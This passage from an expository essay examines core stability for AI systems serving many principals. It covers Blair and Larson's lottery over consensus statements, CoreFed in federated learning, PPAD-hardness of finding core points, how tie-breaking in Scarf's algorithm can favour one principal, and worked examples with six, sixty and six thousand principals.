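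Their test of stability used artificial agents and 81 statements. For every coalition, they solved a linear program to find the largest factor by which it could raise all its members' utilities. No coalition could raise all its members' utilities above what the product-maximising lottery gave them, however polarised the agents were. The statement with the highest total utility became easy to block as polarisation increased.

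The core guarantee applies to the lottery and may not hold for the statement drawn from it. Suppose two of three people want statement X, the third wants Y, and each gets utility 1 from their favourite and 0 from the other. The best lottery gives X a probability of 2/3. The pair cannot block it, because they control only 2/3 of the probability and so cannot do better on their own. But the draw produces Y one time in three, and then two of the three people get utility 0. To choose a single statement, Blair and Larson instead maximise the utility of the worst-off person, without a core guarantee for the result.

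The utilities are also rough. In a test on 42 people's opinions about abortion, the models' probabilities matched people's own ratings better when the models saw more of each opinion, but the correlation stayed fairly low. Multiplying probabilities also tends to penalise long statements, whatever their content. Blair and Larson advise treating the output as material for discussion, not as a binding decision.

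*Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies the same product to federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. An organisation's utility is a constant M minus the model's average error on its data. The paper's method, CoreFed, gives more weight to updates from organisations with low utility. It finds a core-stable model for linear and logistic regression. For neural networks, the paper proves only that no coalition would gain much from a model whose parameters are close to those CoreFed finds.

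They tested CoreFed with three and ten organisations. In one image-recognition test, standard averaging gave three organisations utilities of 0.25, 3.25 and 3.46, while CoreFed gave them 1.63, 3.17 and 3.32. To check stability, they compared CoreFed's model only with the one from standard averaging, which does not rule out that some coalition would prefer a third model.

The choice of M also matters, because a coalition of s organisations out of n blocks only if it can multiply its members' utilities by about n/s. If errors ranged from 0 to 3 and M were 100, all utilities would lie between 97 and 100. Nine organisations out of ten could never achieve the 11% rise they would need, so almost any model would pass. The experiments set M to 1 and 3.

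Organisations that actually left would keep the whole benefit of the model they trained, not a share s/n of it. CoreFed therefore offers a standard of fairness more than a prediction of who will stay. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (2021), an earlier paper, considers actual departures in a simple statistical model and shows that the full group is core-stable if every participant's data set is small enough. The threshold is the amount of noise in the data divided by the true variation between participants.

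AI agents can also form coalitions themselves. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 2,400 trials with agents based on three language models. A five-step prompt led to Nash-stable groupings in 73.2% of cases, 14.8 percentage points more than ordinary step-by-step prompting. A grouping is Nash-stable if no agent would gain by moving alone, which is a different test from the core. If the pairs are AB and CD, A and C might both prefer to pair up, but neither can do that by moving alone.

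Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies the cost of reaching agreement. In his model, N agents exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of M quantities differ by at most ε. If δ is the permitted chance of failure and each task has at most D possible states, the number of messages needed is at most of the order of

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε² × δ²).

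D can be exponential in the length of a task's description, and the bound for agents with limited computing power has further exponential factors. But these agents only have to agree on estimates. Principals who agree about every consequence of a policy could still want different policies, and finding a core point would then be as hard as before.

### What a more capable system can and cannot change

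The hardness theorem applies to every polynomial-time method, whether a person designed it or a training process produced it. A language model is such a method if its total work grows only polynomially with the length of its input, so it cannot find a core point for every list of coalitions unless PPAD is in FP. Choosing steps at random would not help if the cryptographic assumptions behind PPAD's hardness are true, because those assumptions cover randomised attackers too.

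Greater speed helps only a little on the worst inputs. If the running time doubles with each extra principal, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle about ten more in the same time. A more capable system is more useful when it detects structure in its input that makes the problem easy.

The 2026 papers on matching give an example. Nobody knew whether stable matchings in network hypergraphs were easy to find until ChatGPT found a connection for Chandrasekaran and Kalathur between published results, such as a 1986 theorem about paths in trees. Chandrasekaran and Kalathur write that the proof's simplicity "is apparent only in hindsight".

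They left two further questions open: whether a fast algorithm exists for all unimodular hypergraphs, and whether one exists for network hypergraphs when players can join several coalitions. Csáji then showed, also with help from AI, that both problems are PPAD-complete. He proposed the outlines of the gadgets and directed the work. AI assistance thus helped to enlarge the set of cases known to be easy and to show where that set ends, but it did not make any problem in PPAD easier.

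A deployed system could use such results by running a fast test for whether its list of coalitions forms a network hypergraph before choosing a method. Real inputs may also be easy for reasons that no theorem covers, as the 11,000 random markets with couples suggest. Nobody appears to have tested Scarf's algorithm on people's preferences about an AI system, so its typical running time on such inputs is unknown.

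### Who can check a compromise, and who can break it

When the input lists the coalitions, principals can quickly check whether a proposed point is in the core, without trusting the system that proposed it. They can therefore use a powerful but untrusted solver to find a point and a simple program to test it.

A dissatisfied principal who wants to break the compromise can also use this check, going through the list to find a coalition that would make all its members better off, if there is one. The system's difficulty in finding a stable outcome doesn't make such a coalition any harder to find.

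A system that adopts each objection as it arrives may never reach the core. In the triangle of pairs, it would cycle from AB to BC to CA and back to AB, without reaching the core point that gives each pair half its members' time.

Without a list, both sides may face hard problems. Deciding whether a committee is in the core is coNP-complete even for approval ballots, and so is checking whether an outcome is in the core in Martínez Mori and Toriello's public-goods games. An unstable compromise might last because nobody notices the coalition that could block it, but this is weak protection. Finding a blocking coalition may be easy in the case at hand, and anyone who finds one can quickly prove to its other members that it blocks the compromise.

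The system can sometimes supply evidence that makes its compromise easy to check. Becker and colleagues, for example, use payments to prove that a committee is stable. If the system publishes these payments along with the committee, the principals don't have to search through all possible coalitions.

### Choosing among several core points

Principals cannot tell from a stability check whether the system favoured one core point over another. Suppose an assistant has two principals, A and B, who can agree on policy p or policy q. Policy p is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, q is worth 1 to A and 2 to B, and having no agreement is worth 0 to both. Both policies are stable, because each principal prefers either policy to no agreement, and switching from one policy to the other would leave one principal worse off.

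Scarf's algorithm can return either p or q. If it starts with A's column, p has the largest entry in A's row and enters the basis. The weights on A alone and B alone then fall from 1 to 0 together, so either column may leave. If A's column leaves, the algorithm stops at p. If B's column leaves, the algorithm brings in q and stops there.

A natural rule is to remove the starting column whenever possible, because that ends the run immediately. Under this rule, starting with A's column gives p and starting with B's gives q. If a small perturbation is used to break ties instead, the result depends on the perturbation rather than the starting column. When A's entry in b is 1 and B's is 1 + e, the algorithm ends at p from either start. In effect, B has slightly more time to fill than A, so B has to accept the policy that A prefers. If the two entries are swapped, the algorithm ends at q.

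Whoever writes the code can therefore favour a principal through a choice that looks purely technical, and the result will still pass every test of stability. Fixing the rule before anyone reports preferences would make such favouritism harder. Tossing a coin to choose between the two starting columns would give each principal an expected utility of 1.5. Neither safeguard is needed if the principals agree on a criterion for choosing among core points, but applying the criterion can be computationally hard. For example, finding the best stable matching in a laminar hypergraph is NP-hard.

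Scarf's algorithm also tends to produce one-sided results. Faenza and colleagues showed that, for stable marriage with the usual ranking matrix, it cannot return a stable matching that gives everybody a middling partner, even though such a matching may seem the best compromise.

Maximising a product of utilities avoids these problems in the divisible cases. Each principal gets the same utility under every plan that maximises the product, so the starting point cannot affect who gains. But maximising the product still selects one core point among many, and principals can ask why they should prefer it.

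In committee elections, the number of voters needed to claim a seat affects how many stable committees there are to choose from. *Computation of Approximately Stable Committees in Approval-based Elections* gives an example with five voters and three seats. Three voters approve a, b and c, and the other two approve d and e. The usual quota is 5/3 voters per seat. The committee {a, b, c} is unstable because the two minority voters can claim a seat for d. The other nine possible committees are all stable. They include {a, d, e}, which gives the minority two of the three seats, because the three majority voters fall just short of the 10/3 needed to claim two.

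The Droop quota, which is lower, is the number of voters divided by one more than the number of seats. Here it is 5/4, so two seats require more than 2.5 voters, and the majority can block {a, d, e}. The six committees with two seats for the majority and one for the minority remain stable. Becker and colleagues show that their algorithm can also find a committee that is stable at this quota in polynomial time. Choosing among the six still requires a criterion other than stability.

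### Is an ideal that nobody can compute a poor target?

Daskalakis and colleagues used the hardness of finding Nash equilibria to question the concept's role in economics. If finding an equilibrium is intractable, players in some games will take far too long to reach one. The computer scientist Kamal Jain similarly remarked that if your laptop can't find an equilibrium, the market can't either. A market is itself a kind of computation, so if markets always reached equilibrium quickly, simulating one would be a fast algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem.

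The same argument applies to principals who bargain among themselves. Unless PPAD is in FP, no bargaining process that a computer can simulate efficiently will reach a core point quickly in every balanced game. A critic can argue further that a designer should not give an AI system a goal it cannot always meet. A system with such a goal might run indefinitely, or settle for an outcome that depends on when it ran out of time.

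Defenders of Nash equilibrium reply that the hard games may look nothing like those that people play, and that an equilibrium describes where play would settle and need not explain how players get there. Both replies also apply to the core, although the first needs evidence about real inputs, which is scarce. The second is stronger for a compromise than for a market, because a central system can spend a week searching for a core point, and the principals only need to check the result.

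The system can also use core stability to compare proposals, even if it cannot find a core-stable one. For any proposal, one pass through the list finds the largest amount by which some coalition could raise the utility of all its members. Among the proposals it can find, the system can choose the one for which this amount is smallest. But it may still be unable to get within a given distance of the core, since the problem stays PPAD-hard even with a tolerance of almost a third of the range of utilities.

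Another response is to replace the core with a target that is easy to compute. Blair and Larson, and Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, do this by making a coalition's power depend only on its size. Suppose one of ten hospitals holds most of the useful data and could leave and train a good model alone. The substitute still counts that hospital as only one tenth of the group, which may not be enough to keep it in the project. But the substitute is the better target if the aim is to treat the hospitals' patients equally, because the ordinary core rewards bargaining power and can even leave a player with nothing, as the outcome (0, 2, 2) did in the first section.

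The intractability argument therefore shows that an AI system cannot be relied on to produce a core point for any list of coalitions within a fixed time. The system can still be told to search until a deadline and then return either a core point that has passed the check or the best proposal found, along with the coalition that could still block it, so that the principals know which they have received.

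### Six, sixty and six thousand principals

Six principals can form 56 coalitions of two to five members. If each coalition can offer its members one package of benefits, these coalitions and the six single players give 62 columns. Scarf's algorithm then visits at most 11.9 million positions, which takes up to about two minutes at 100,000 pivots a second.

With so few principals, the system can also compare core points instead of accepting the first one it finds. Each principal belongs to 30 of the coalitions, so each entry of a core point needs only 31 possible levels, including 0. At 10,000 checks a second, one processor can test all 31^6 (about 890 million) candidates in about a day. They include the best core point under any criterion that favours higher utilities, such as the utility of the worst-off principal. This is because any core point becomes a candidate when each entry is raised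 to the lowest payoff that the principal gets in the coalitions that support the point. The outcome stays attainable, and no coalition gains a reason to block.

This assumes that the six can share time between coalitions. If they must choose one policy from a fixed set, the game may be unbalanced and the core may be empty. The system should then test each policy against the 56 packages and say so if none is stable.

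Sixty principals can form more than 10^18 coalitions, too many to list. The principals first have to decide what gives a coalition its power. If coalitions could leave with their own data, money or staff, the system should ask which alliances are realistic, since there may be only a few hundred. If these alliances form a network hypergraph and each principal can join only one, the algorithm of Chandrasekaran and Kalathur quickly finds a stable set of whole coalitions. Otherwise, the system can run Scarf's algorithm with a deadline and check whatever it returns.

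If the sixty principals have equal standing and cannot leave, a coalition's share should depend on its size, and maximising the product is the better choice. With 1,000 candidate statements of 50 tokens each, Blair and Larson's method needs 60 × 1,000 × 50 = 3 million token probabilities and then has to solve a small convex program. Because the result is proven to be stable, there is no need to test the coalitions one by one. The principals would have to accept a lottery, and their language models would have to represent their opinions well.

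With 6,000 principals, even asking about coalitions is impractical, but each person can fill in an approval ballot. Suppose they choose ten principles for the assistant from a list of 200. Any 600 people can then claim one principle, and the algorithm of Becker and colleagues finds a set of ten that no coalition can block. It makes at most 644 swaps. In each round it tests up to 10 × 190 = 1,900 possible swaps and solves a linear program for each, so it solves at most about 1.2 million programs. At one second each, they would take two weeks on one processor or a few hours on a hundred.

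The result also protects groups that never organise. If 1,200 people all approve a principle that was not chosen, at least one of them approves two or more of the chosen ones. Under the Droop quota, a group of 546 people is large enough to be entitled to a principle.

This guarantee is based on how many approved principles each person gets, so the ballots give a rule about privacy the same weight as a rule about tone. It also assumes that the ten principles can operate together, although "always follow the user's instructions" and "refuse dangerous requests" will sometimes conflict. The organisers would have to remove such conflicts from the list before the vote, which gives them influence that no stability test measures. Publishing the payments would let anyone verify the result, but it would reveal part of each person's ballot, because people pay only for principles they approve. An independent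 auditor could check the payments privately instead.
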